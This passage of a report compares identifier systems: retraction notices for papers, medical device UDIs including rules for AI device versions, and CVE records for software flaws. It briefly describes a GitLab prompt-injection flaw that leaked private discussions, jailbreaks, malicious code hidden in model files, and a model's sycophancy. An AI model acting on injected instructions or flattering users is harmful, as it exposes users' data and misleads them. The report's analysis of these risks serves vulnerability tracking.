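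Some of the other authors may not have had time to learn of the retraction. Medical journals can take more than seven months to publish a submitted article, so an article from January may cite a paper that a journal retracted in December. The word search could also have missed unusual phrasing. Neither problem is likely to explain a figure as low as 5.4%, especially since some papers are cited for years after retraction. Citations also appeared in much the same parts of articles before and after retraction, which suggests that most authors continued to use the papers as ordinary evidence.

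Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, they received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later. Many researchers evidently learn of retractions, but the retracted papers still received about two citations each in the second year, and researchers who cite such papers rarely mention the retraction.

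News of a retraction spreads best when the case is famous. Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism is probably the best-known retraction in medicine. An earlier study summarised by Hsiao and Schneider found that 72% of citations to it between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that widely cited papers lose proportionally more citations after retraction than obscure ones and attract more online attention. Publicity probably accounts for much of the difference, since the obscure papers' identifiers work just as well.

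Authors can miss a retraction even when the paper has a correct identifier and a public database marks it as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, contained 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Yet 212 of the papers were cited in work published a year or more after their retraction.

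### Getting the notice to the reader

Many researchers save papers on their computers and cite them months or years later without returning to the journal's website. Crossref launched its Crossmark service in 2012 partly for these readers. A publisher puts a button on the paper's web page and in the PDF, and anyone who clicks it can see whether the publisher has since corrected or retracted the paper. Crossref requires participating publishers to put the button on all new papers, because publishers cannot add it later to a file that someone has already downloaded.

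The publisher still has to report the retraction to Crossref, which then adds a link to the notice in the original paper's record. Crossref's *Participating in Crossmark* lists twelve types of update, from a correction to a full withdrawal, and lets publishers fix spelling mistakes without reporting them.

Publishers were slow to adopt Crossmark. When Crossref stopped charging extra for it in January 2020, 440 members had adopted the service and 12.56% of the journal articles in Crossref's records had any Crossmark data. Crossref's *Encouraging even greater reporting of corrections and retractions* acknowledged that publishers were leaving many retractions unregistered and asked them to report these even if they did not use the Crossmark button. The articles Hsiao and Schneider studied date from 2019 or earlier, so their results show how poorly warnings spread when most papers lacked Crossmark,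 but not whether the button helps.

Readers also have to click on the logo. At a meeting described in Crossref's *Research integrity roundtable 2024*, participants valued being able to check an old PDF, but some suggested that the logo on web pages should change when there is a problem. They also said it was hard to tell whether a publisher had set up every part of the system correctly.

Crossref has since reduced its dependence on publishers' reports. In September 2023 it announced that it had acquired the database of Retraction Watch, a group that tracks retractions independently. It later added the entries to its public API, according to a notice on Crossref's *Evolving our support for text and data mining* page. By October 30, 2026, the database covered 62,735 retracted papers.

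Combining such lists is worthwhile because they differ so much. Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them* cites a comparison by Schneider, Lee, Zheng and Salami of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two commercial databases. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one database marked as retracted, all four agreed on only 3%. Some of the disagreement may reflect which journals each database covers, but a researcher who checks only one could still miss a retraction that another lists.

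Software can check for retractions when an author needs the information. Zotero, a reference manager for researchers, can compare a user's library with lists of retracted papers, according to infoDOCKET's *Retracted Scientific Paper Persists in New Citations, Study Finds*. The author then gets the warning without visiting the journal's page or clicking a button.

Another program, the Feet of Clay Detector, looks for published articles that cite retracted papers so that people can reassess them. Mohasel Arjomandi tested how well such citations predict retraction, using 10.5 million biomedical papers and the retractions known in January 2024. Over the next 33 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted paper and 0.035% of those that cited none. This gap arose partly because retractions cluster in particular journals, but among papers from the same journal and year,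 the odds of retraction were still about three times as high for those that cited one retracted paper. Even so, journals retracted fewer than one in 300 of the papers that cited retracted work. An editor can use these citations to decide which papers to check first, but still has to find out whether each one relied on the faulty result.

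## Medical devices: the Unique Device Identifier

People who report harm from a medical device often cannot identify the exact device. In the United States, these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. A report might give the brand name of a hip implant, but the manufacturer may sell that brand in many sizes and may have changed the design several times.

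*Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* found that, for most of the reports, the manufacturer never received the suspect implant and so could not examine it. Finding the cause is especially difficult if nobody has identified the device either.

Researchers also need to know how many patients have a device. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* database counted 1,016 adverse events (reported harms or malfunctions) involving MAGEC rods, which surgeons implant in children's spines. The manufacturer did not publish the number of children with the rods, so the researchers took a published figure of 3,000 patients by May 2019, guessed that another 3,000 had followed by late 2023, and concluded that the reports represented about one in six of the children. The true proportion could be quite different, because half of the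 total is a guess and one child could account for several reports, particularly as most children have two rods.

Insurance claims could have supplied better numbers if they had identified the device. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why Insurance Claims Should Include Medical Device Identification* (2016) pointed out that American claims listed the drugs a patient had received but recorded an implant only as something like "hip replacement surgery". Researchers could count how many patients needed a second operation but could not tell whether one model failed more often than others.

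In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up an identification system. The result is the Unique Device Identifier (UDI), a code that appears on a device's label and packaging.

### What the code contains

A UDI has two parts. The regulations in eCFR, the US government's online legal code, call them the device identifier and the production identifier.

| Part | What it identifies | What it can contain |
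|---|---|---|
| Device identifier | The company responsible for the label, and the version or model | A fixed code |
| Production identifier | The batch or the individual item | Lot number, serial number, expiry date, manufacturing date |

The EU's system comes from *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. In this system, the production identifier can also contain a "software identification", such as a revision number.

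A thousand syringes from one batch can share a UDI, so the identifier is not always unique to a single item. The European Union is stricter about implants. It requires a serial number for powered implants, such as pacemakers, and at least a lot number for all others.

Manufacturers create the codes under the rules of an approved issuing agency. BSI, the British standards body, lists three agencies that both the US and the EU recognise (GS1, HIBCC and ICCBBA) and a fourth, IFA, that only the EU recognises. A model may have codes from two agencies, but only one from each. The US rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, bars manufacturers from ever reusing a discontinued model's device identifier for a different device, so a hospital record still identifies the right model decades later.

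The company also enters each device identifier, with a description of the product, in the FDA's public Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID). GUDID holds the device identifier and the type of production identifier on the label, but not the numbers of individual devices, according to the legal news site LexBlog. A nurse who scans a box can look up the manufacturer and model and compare the lot number with a recall notice. GUDID does not show which hospital or patient received that lot.

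Under the European Union rules for the equivalent database, nobody may assume that a device complies with the law just because its identifier is in the database. Manufacturers supply the information, must periodically check it, and have 30 days to report a change that does not require a new device identifier. The database keeps the records of devices that are no longer on sale, which matters for implants because they can stay in patients long after the manufacturer has replaced the model.

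### Sixteen years from law to last deadline

The FDA took six years to turn the 2007 law into a final rule, *Unique Device Identification System* (2013). It applied the rule first to Class III devices, which are the most dangerous of the three classes in US law if something goes wrong. The later dates below come from the FDA's *UDI Compliance Policies and UDI Rule Compliance Dates*.

| Date | Step |
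|---|---|
| September 27, 2007 | The law takes effect |
| September 24, 2013 | The FDA publishes the final rule |
| September 24, 2014 | Class III devices need a UDI and a GUDID entry |
| September 24, 2015 | The same applies to implants and to devices that support or sustain life |
| September 24, 2016 | The same applies to Class II devices |
| September 24, 2018 | Original deadline for Class I and unclassified devices |
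| September 24, 2022 | The FDA starts to enforce labelling for most of these low-risk devices |
| December 8, 2022 | The FDA starts to enforce GUDID entries for them |
| September 24, 2023 | Manufacturers must stop putting older FDA code numbers on newly labelled devices |

Stand-alone software, meaning a program that is itself a medical device, had the same deadlines as other devices in its class. Some of the simplest Class I devices are exempt altogether.

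Manufacturers had to redesign labels, print new packaging and fill in the database. AdvaMed, their trade association, praised the FDA for listening to its concerns but warned that the process would be costly and burdensome if the agency handled it badly, according to McGuireWoods' *FDA Finalizes Rule on Unique Device Identification System* (2013). The FDA made some concessions. For example, it dropped a plan to make manufacturers mark the code directly on implants, though it kept the requirement for devices that hospitals clean and reuse.

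### When software needs a new identifier

The European rule on software, in Annex VI, Part C of the Medical Device Regulation, is the closest existing precedent for deciding when an AI system has become a new version. It separates changes that alter what the software does for a patient from routine maintenance. *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), non-binding guidance from the MDCG, a group of national regulators, adds some details. The examples in the table are invented and concern a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

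| Identifier | When the manufacturer needs a new one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UDI-DI, which groups related versions | The intended purpose, risk class or essential design changes | The program starts to recommend treatments as well |
| Device identifier (UDI-DI) | The original performance, the safety or the interpretation of data changes | The manufacturer retrains the detection algorithm, and it now finds smaller clots |
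| Production identifier (UDI-PI) | The manufacturer makes a minor revision, such as a bug fix, a security patch or an improvement in efficiency | The manufacturer closes a security hole in the login page |

The Basic UDI-DI works much like the single DOI that Zenodo assigns to all versions of a work. It never appears on a package, but certificates refer to it, and it is the main key to the records in the European database. The rule lets regulators find every version of a program and lets a hospital record the particular version it used.

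Most changes are easy to classify, but the rule mixes two kinds of test. One is based on a change's effects, such as a difference in performance. The other is based on which component changes, and the list of changes that need a new device identifier includes new or modified algorithms, database structures, operating platforms and user interfaces. If the manufacturer rewrites the stroke program's algorithm so that it runs twice as fast and gives identical results, the modified algorithm suggests a new device identifier, but the improvement in operating efficiency suggests a new production identifier. The sensible reading is that the effects determine which identifier must change, since the rule presents the components as examples of changes that affect performance, safety or interpretation.

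Bug fixes raise a similar difficulty. Under the rule they are "generally" minor, but a fix that corrects wrong diagnoses changes performance. OpenAI's image-encoding repair of September 2026 would be a borderline case, needing a new device identifier only if it materially changed customers' results.

MDCG also says that a change of version number requires a new device identifier. Under a literal reading, a manufacturer that moved from version 4.1.2 to 4.1.3 to close a security hole would need a new identifier, although the regulation treats security patches as minor. The manufacturer can avoid the conflict by keeping the version number and identifying the patch another way, such as with a build number.

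American manufacturers have more discretion. According to FindLaw's *Changes that require use of a new device identifier*, a change that produces a new "version or model" requires a new device identifier. But the eCFR defines a version or model as all devices with the same specifications, performance, size and composition "within limits set by the labeler". Two companies could therefore make the same improvement to similar programs, and only one might treat the result as a new version.

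The European Union rules also cover devices that can be configured in different ways. A CT scanner, for example, can consist of various combinations of tables, tubes and consoles. The manufacturer assigns one device identifier to a documented group of possible combinations and a production identifier to each scanner it supplies. Any component that is itself a device and is sold separately has its own UDI. An AI provider could similarly register a documented range of system prompts, filters and tools under one identifier and log the exact combination separately.

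Software has no physical package to label, so the program must display its UDI in plain text on a screen that users can easily reach, such as the "about" page or the start-up screen. Software without a screen must be able to send the UDI through an API. This makes the identifier much easier to find than the dated snapshot behind most chatbots. However, the UDI is still the manufacturer's own statement, and the rules do not require a hash or any other means for a hospital to check that the program it is running matches the UDI.

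### AI devices that change under an approved plan

A manufacturer normally has to submit to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because a manufacturer may want to retrain a model every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

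A plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company behind the stroke program might plan to retrain it once a year on new scans and release the new model only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one without raising more false alarms. If a retrained model passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails and the company cannot fix the problem, the company must record the failure and leave the old model in place. The plan cannot change the device's intended use, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan is generally breaking the law.

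The FDA says in the December 2024 text of the guidance that a new version or model requires a new UDI even if the change was approved in advance. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law firm's summary of the August 2025 text, reports the same requirement. In Europe, each yearly retraining that improved the stroke program's performance would require a new device identifier. Under the American definition of a version, however, the company might set its limits wide enough to cover several years of retraining. Doctors would then have to distinguish the models by the production identifier or by other information from the manufacturer.

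The FDA recommends that the label supply some of this information. It should state that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. As the manufacturer makes changes, the label should describe them, summarise current performance and include how users will learn of updates, for instance through a version history. It should not describe improvements that the available version does not yet have.

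A plan may also allow different changes at different sites. The stroke program could automatically adapt to older scanners at one hospital and to younger patients at another, so the two hospitals would be running different weights under one product name. The FDA wants the label to reflect these changes, but the guidance does not say that each site's model always counts as a new version. To identify the weights used, an investigator might need the hospital's name and the date of the scan as well as the UDI.

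The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. The letter therefore identifies the rules for changing the model, but the model may change several times under those rules.

Many devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law does require the comparison to use a fixed version, the one the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a company could compare its product with a version the agency had never reviewed. A changed version can be used for comparison once it has gone through a later application. Evaluations of AI models could likewise name one tested version as the baseline, so that nobody mistakes a later update for the model that was tested.

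### How often anyone records the code

In October 2022 the FDA added two fields to its public data on adverse events, one for the device identifier and one for a partly redacted version of the full UDI. openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* warns that some reports have no UDI and that the data are not validated, but it does not state how many reports include one. Before the change, the FDA often removed UDIs from the public versions of reports, as Medical Xpress (2018) noted.

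Redaction frustrated the people who wanted to use the data. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that the analyst Tomes urged the FDA to stop the practice and to have doctors send reports directly to the agency rather than to the manufacturer first. Tomes owns a company that sells software for finding patterns in these reports, so she had a commercial interest in better data, but patients and researchers would have benefited too.

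Researchers still search for reports by name. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* identified relevant reports published up to August 2024 by searching for manufacturer and product names. This is understandable because older reports have no UDI, but researchers must then deal with the misspellings and shared brand names that the UDI was supposed to eliminate.

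Software is particularly hard to find. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 adverse events under the FDA's product codes for stand-alone software, out of 5.1 million reports for all devices between 2015 and 2019. The count leaves out faults in software that is part of a larger machine, so it is far too incomplete to show that medical software rarely causes harm.

Hospitals have been slow to record UDIs. American law requires manufacturers to print the codes but does not require hospitals to record them when they treat a patient. Medical Xpress reported in 2018 that neither patients' electronic records nor hospitals' supply systems had a place for the codes. *The unique device identifier* (Wonder, 2023) summarised a *Health Affairs* article which found that only a few institutions were tracking UDIs.

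Requiring hospitals to record UDIs may not be enough to make devices traceable. South Korean hospitals must document the UDIs of implants, yet *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* could not determine which catheter a patient had received or which lot it came from. The study used hospital records converted to a common format, and the conversion did not routinely include UDIs. The converted records identified the devices only as "PD catheter", so the study could examine complications from catheters as a group but could not look for a faulty model or batch.

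Another Korean study, *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, considered whether researchers could use brand names or model numbers instead. Hospital records did not contain the brand names. Model numbers were unreliable because different artificial joints sometimes had the same number, and a single joint could have several. The study supports the argument for a dedicated identifier, even though hospitals have made little use of the existing one.

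### Identifiers on insurance claims

Including the device identifier in insurance claims would be especially valuable because claims data can be used to track patients who change hospitals. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Unique Device Identifiers Improve Safety and Quality* (2016) argued that the system would deliver its main benefits only when both health records and claims included the identifier. But in the summer of 2023 a federal advisory committee on health statistics recommended against requiring it on electronic claims for implant operations, according to the trade fair organiser Medtec China.

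Matching old billing codes to UDIs is a poor substitute. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* cites a Korean study by Choi and colleagues, who tried to match 42,171 insurance codes with nearly two million registered UDIs. Only 32.62% of the insurance codes matched any UDI, and those that did matched an average of 53. A claim with one of these codes may therefore be enough to estimate spending on a type of device, but not to identify which model is failing.

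NESTcc, an American organisation that promotes research on devices in everyday use, says the UDI could make adverse event reports more precise, improve counts of those events and make safety alerts clearer. These are good reasons to expect a benefit. The dialysis and spinal rod studies also show what researchers lose when the code or a count of patients is missing. But none of this evidence measures how many injuries the UDI has prevented, or how much faster hospitals now find recalled devices.

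### The European database in 2026

The EU's counterpart to GUDID is the European Database on Medical Devices (EUDAMED). In 2026, nine years after the Medical Device Regulation, regulators and companies were still settling how to use it. RAPS's *MDCG* article describes guidance from that year in which the Medical Device Coordination Group said that only manufacturers should assign device identifiers. Manufacturers and distributors had been using the codes inconsistently as companies added devices to the database. If a distributor assigns its own identifier to a product, an investigator may find two entries and conclude that they refer to different devices.

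The regulation already covers one legitimate reason for a second code. A company that repackages a device under its own label must keep a record of the original manufacturer's UDI. Someone who finds a fault in the relabelled product can then trace it to the original device if the company cooperates. A similar duty would suit companies that sell AI models under their own names, although fine-tuning, unlike relabelling, changes the product itself.

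Access to EUDAMED is also unresolved. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies assess riskier devices before they go on sale. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group asked the authorities in 2026 to give notified bodies access to the database so that they could concentrate on the devices most likely to cause harm. The request was part of a debate over wider reforms that the European Commission had proposed in December 2025. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

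### Codes that hospitals did not have to scan

The main weakness of the American system is that Congress and the FDA put duties on manufacturers long before anyone required hospitals to use the identifiers. Ben Moscovitch of Pew Charitable Trusts told reporters in 2018, "Devices having UDIs isn't enough. They actually have to be used." A hospital that scans every implant has to pay for equipment, software and staff time. Much of the benefit goes to researchers and to patients elsewhere, so many hospitals had little financial reason to start scanning.

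Defenders reply that the codes had to come first, because hospital staff cannot scan a barcode until it is on the packaging. They can also say that it is too early to judge the system. The FDA began enforcing the rules for most low-risk devices only in September 2022 and added UDI fields to its public reports a month later. That November, NESTcc published *Achieving Unique Device Identifiers in Real World Data Sources* (2022), a draft playbook to help hospitals record the codes during treatment. *Unique Device Identifiers for Medical Devices at 10 Years* (2023), a commentary for the tenth anniversary of the FDA's rule, was still discussing the steps needed to achieve the public health benefits.

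This defence is fair for bandages and thermometers but much less convincing for implants, which have needed UDIs since 2015 and for which a permanent record matters most. Hospitals had eight years to begin recording those codes before the *Health Affairs* article found that few institutions were doing so. According to Medtec China, many specialists expect adoption to continue gradually but see no prospect of a big increase without a new legal requirement. They doubt it will come from the FDA, which has already done what Congress asked.

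China is trying to make the UDI part of routine hospital work. From June 1, 2027, all Class II devices there must have one. *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* describes a plan to link the UDI with insurance and purchasing codes, so that staff scan an item when it arrives, leaves the storeroom, is used and is billed. If payment depends on the scan, hospitals will have a strong reason to do it. The plan is too recent to show whether this produces better safety data.

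Recording the UDI can be much cheaper for software, because a program can add its own UDI to every result it sends. A hospital would not need to buy scanners or give nurses extra work. It would still need a field for the UDI in the patient's record, and someone would have to copy the UDI into any report of harm.

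## Software: CVE numbers, product names and ingredient lists

In software security, a flaw and the product that contains it have separate identifiers. The flaw's identifier is usually a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2021-44228. The product's identifier may be a name from a central dictionary, a name based on where the software came from, or a hash.

A company can keep a list of the software it runs and have a program compare it with a list of known flaws. Nobody has to scan a barcode, so this largely avoids the expense that discouraged hospitals from recording device identifiers. But the comparison fails when the two lists use different names for the same product, which happens often.

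### How a flaw gets its number

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the CVE Program, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. The program authorises several hundred organisations to issue CVE numbers. Many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products, and others are open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the organisation whose remit fits best, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the supervising body must have another organisation assign a number, also within 72 hours. A supplier therefore cannot keep a public flaw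 off the list by ignoring it. Book publishers and device makers face no such check, because nobody else can number their products.

The issuer must publish a record within 72 hours of making a CVE number public. The record must include a description, a public reference and at least one product that is or might be affected. It should also list the versions that contain a fix.

The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces a typical record, CVE-2024-3303. It describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads) to extract the contents of a private discussion. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to before 17.8.2. An administrator who runs 17.7.2 can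 therefore tell that it needs an update. The summary does not identify the language model GitLab was using.

Products that share the same faulty code must share one CVE number. A flaw in a popular software library (ready-made code that programmers include in their own programs) therefore has one number, however many programs contain it. But nobody can list all those programs in the record, so each company has to find out what its own software contains.

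### Three ways to identify a product

The table shows three identifiers for version 2.14.1 of Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events.

| Scheme | Who creates the identifier | Identifier for Log4j 2.14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) | The US standards agency NIST, which keeps a central dictionary | `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*` |
| purl (package URL) | Anyone who knows where the package came from | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` |
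| Hash | A program, from the file itself | 64 letters and digits, if the program uses the common SHA-256 method |

A CPE name contains the supplier, product and version. Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have traditionally added these names to CVE records. Central control should mean that everyone uses the same name, but users have to wait for an analyst to choose it.

A purl combines the type of package repository with the package's name and version there, so two people who independently download the same package should write the same string without a central body assigning it. This works well for open-source code, but commercial programs often have no public repository to refer to. A working group of the security organisation OWASP is trying to extend purls to them.

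A hash is too sensitive for most searches. If a programmer rebuilds Log4j from the same source code on another machine, the new file may have a different hash even though it has the same flaw.

### How a search misses Log4j

On December 9, 2021, word spread of a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take over a computer by getting a program to log a specially written line of text. Typing the line into a website's search box could be enough. The flaw was given the identifier CVE-2021-44228 and affected versions of Log4j 2 up to 2.14.1.

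Suppose a bank has three copies of the library. The first is the ordinary Java package. The bank's inventory program guessed its CPE name from the file name and recorded the product as `log4j-core`. The NVD calls it `log4j`, so an exact search for that name misses this copy. The second came with Debian, a version of Linux that calls its package `liblog4j2-java`, and a search for the Java purl misses it too. The third is inside Pax Logging, a separate project's package that includes Log4j's code and whose name and hash both differ from the original's.

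The bank's program reports no matches although all three copies are vulnerable. It could find them with a list of equivalent names, but somebody has to compile one. For example, GitHub, a site for sharing code, lists the Pax Logging package separately in its advisory on the flaw. People who publish altered copies of AI models create much the same problem.

Even when the names match, the version numbers may be wrong. In *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019) built a program to extract product names and versions from written descriptions of flaws, then compared the results with the NVD's structured entries. The data covered 78,296 CVE numbers and 70,569 reports over 20 years. Only 59.82% of the descriptions exactly matched the NVD entry.

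A mismatch does not show which side is wrong, and many were probably harmless. But when the researchers examined individual cases, they found NVD entries that listed too many versions and others that listed too few. Listing too many wastes people's time, but listing too few is worse because a company may leave a vulnerable program running.

### Ingredient lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. If the bank had one for each program it runs, it could search them for Log4j instead of asking every supplier. The US government's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials* (2021) sets out seven basic fields, including each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies.

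These dependencies are why Log4j was so hard to find. Many programmers used it unintentionally, because they had chosen a library that used a second library, which used Log4j. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021), James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. That was over 8% of the collection. In more than 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was at least two steps away, and in most it was about five.

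Google soon corrected the count. The CVE record had listed two parts of Log4j as affected products, `log4j-core` and `log4j-api`, but only `log4j-core` contained the flaw. Without `log4j-api`, the count fell by roughly half, to about 17,000.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the response to the Log4j vulnerability in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). One federal department told the panel it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The panel thought ingredient lists could make finding vulnerable software faster but found the existing ones of limited use. Suppliers filled in the fields differently and sometimes left out version numbers, so customers could not easily process the lists automatically.

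Log4j is therefore a good argument for ingredient lists, but it doesn't show that they work, because few organisations had usable ones at the time. The lists also need regular updates. The first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete, and the remaining weakness received its own number, CVE-2021-45046. A company that had searched its systems and installed 2.15.0 everywhere had to search again within days.

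Matching a flaw in a component to the products that contain it is still difficult. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on July 30, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this harder. Olandt recommended adding the original source code's purl to ingredient lists, so that people can search for the source even when the supplier has renamed the package. For the bank's Debian copy, this would mean recording Apache's purl as well as Debian's. AI researchers have proposed similar bills of materials for models.

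### One database and one funder

NVD analysts used to try to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record. They fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) reported that its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

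On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to process every software flaw it lists. It now prioritizes flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm and lists the others without immediately adding details. It moved unprocessed records from before March 1, 2026, into a category called "Not Scheduled", though users can email NIST to ask it to process particular records.

A record without a CPE name is still in the database, but a search by CPE name will not find it. The bank would see no result and might reasonably conclude that its software was safe. CVE records do have an "unknown" status for products that may be affected, but a program has to find the record before it can read the status. A registry for AI models should let users distinguish "nobody has checked" from "not affected".

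The organisations that issue CVE numbers can supply product identifiers themselves. Tom Alrich, who leads the OWASP working group on purls, told CyberScoop that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records still have no machine-readable identifier, but the article gives no figure (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Alrich has an interest in promoting purls, but NIST's retreat makes his complaint plausible. He says CISA's plan for improving the records, published that September, does not address the problem.

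The supply of CVE numbers nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned that a break in service could harm national databases, security tools and the response to attacks. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones after April 16. Hours before the deadline, CISA extended the contract by 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* put the value of the whole contract at $57.8 million.

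The next deadline, in March 2026, passed more quietly. A CSO article reposted on longform.social quotes minutes of a January meeting at which the program's board heard there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA told CSO that the program was fully funded. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June supporters planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law. By August, officials were warning that rigid legal rules could make it harder for the program to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

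By late 2026 the immediate danger had passed, but the program still depended on one agency's budget, and its workload was growing fast. Starks reports that the program published more than 67,000 new records between January and mid-September 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. AI tools that find flaws account for some of the increase.

CIRCL has started an alternative called GCVE, in which organisations can issue numbers without a central body. It lists the GitLab flaw as GCVE-0-2024-3303, keeping the original digits so that a program can easily match it to the CVE number. Organisations could keep issuing numbers through GCVE if the CVE Program stopped, but it would not replace the NVD's analysts, who do the more expensive work of deciding which products are affected.

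### Can a model have a CVE number?

In principle, the CVE rules allow numbers for vulnerabilities in AI systems. Since 2024 the rules have applied to every kind of technology, and notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop describe the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" An organisation that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one simply because the product is an AI system.

Other rules exclude many complaints about models. A flaw must affect security, so GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 would not have qualified. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count either, which probably rules out most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Products that have never been publicly available should not get CVE numbers, which excludes unreleased models.

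NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE number to a model is nearly always a mistake. Some supposed model flaws are faults in the software that loads the weights. For example, some file formats let an attacker hide a program in a model file and have it run when someone opens the file. Converting the model to a safer format removes the danger, so the CVE number should go to the loading software.

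NVIDIA argues that during jailbreaks and similar attacks, the model is still calculating exactly as its developer trained it to. It compares these attacks to typing database commands into a website's form. The database correctly runs the commands, and the fault lies with the website for passing them on. Nearly all models are open to such attacks, so a separate CVE number for each model would give users no information they could act on.

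NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this. It sells the chips that run most large models and publishes its own models, and a long public list of model flaws could discourage customers. However, it also makes software for running models, and it wants many CVE numbers assigned to that kind of software. The CVE Program's working group on AI reached a similar view. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October record the group's finding that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models.

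A website can reject database commands because programmers know what they look like, but an application's developer may have no reliable way to block sentences that might mislead a language model, because nobody can list them all. Versions of a model can also differ. If one snapshot reveals private data in response to a certain prompt and the next does not, users could respond to a notice naming the first by switching to the next.

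### Proposals for separate AI records

In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue that the CVE system suits fixed faults in code, while many AI faults come from training data or from the way a model learns. They propose a separate database in which each flaw would have an "AI-CVE ID" and a record with 15 fields, including details of the model, the root cause, the affected products and the remedy.

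Their sample record shows how hard such a form is to fill in. It describes an attack that works out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. It gives the model's name as "Google Prediction API & Amazon ML", its version as "2017" and its creator as Facebook. The CPE entries, such as `2024/google/cloud/ModelV01`, do not follow the CPE format. A customer could not use this record to tell whether a given model was affected. The attack also works against many models, so the sample is the sort of entry that NVIDIA considers useless.

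Other proposals would build on existing systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* proposes adding new standards for AI flaws to the CVE Program, though the company sells security products and would gain from more attention to such flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a centre that would label reports and pass them to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything labelled "Llama 3.3". This would help with flaws that affect many companies' models, because the finder now has to notify each developer separately, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

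All of these schemes need someone at the developer to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws.

AI companies are joining the CVE Program, but mainly to report flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's August *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a pilot for frontier AI researchers that works within the existing rules. The pilot would help a company issue a CVE number when its model finds a flaw in a web browser, but it does not settle whether the model itself can have a CVE number.

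### One backdoor and four copies

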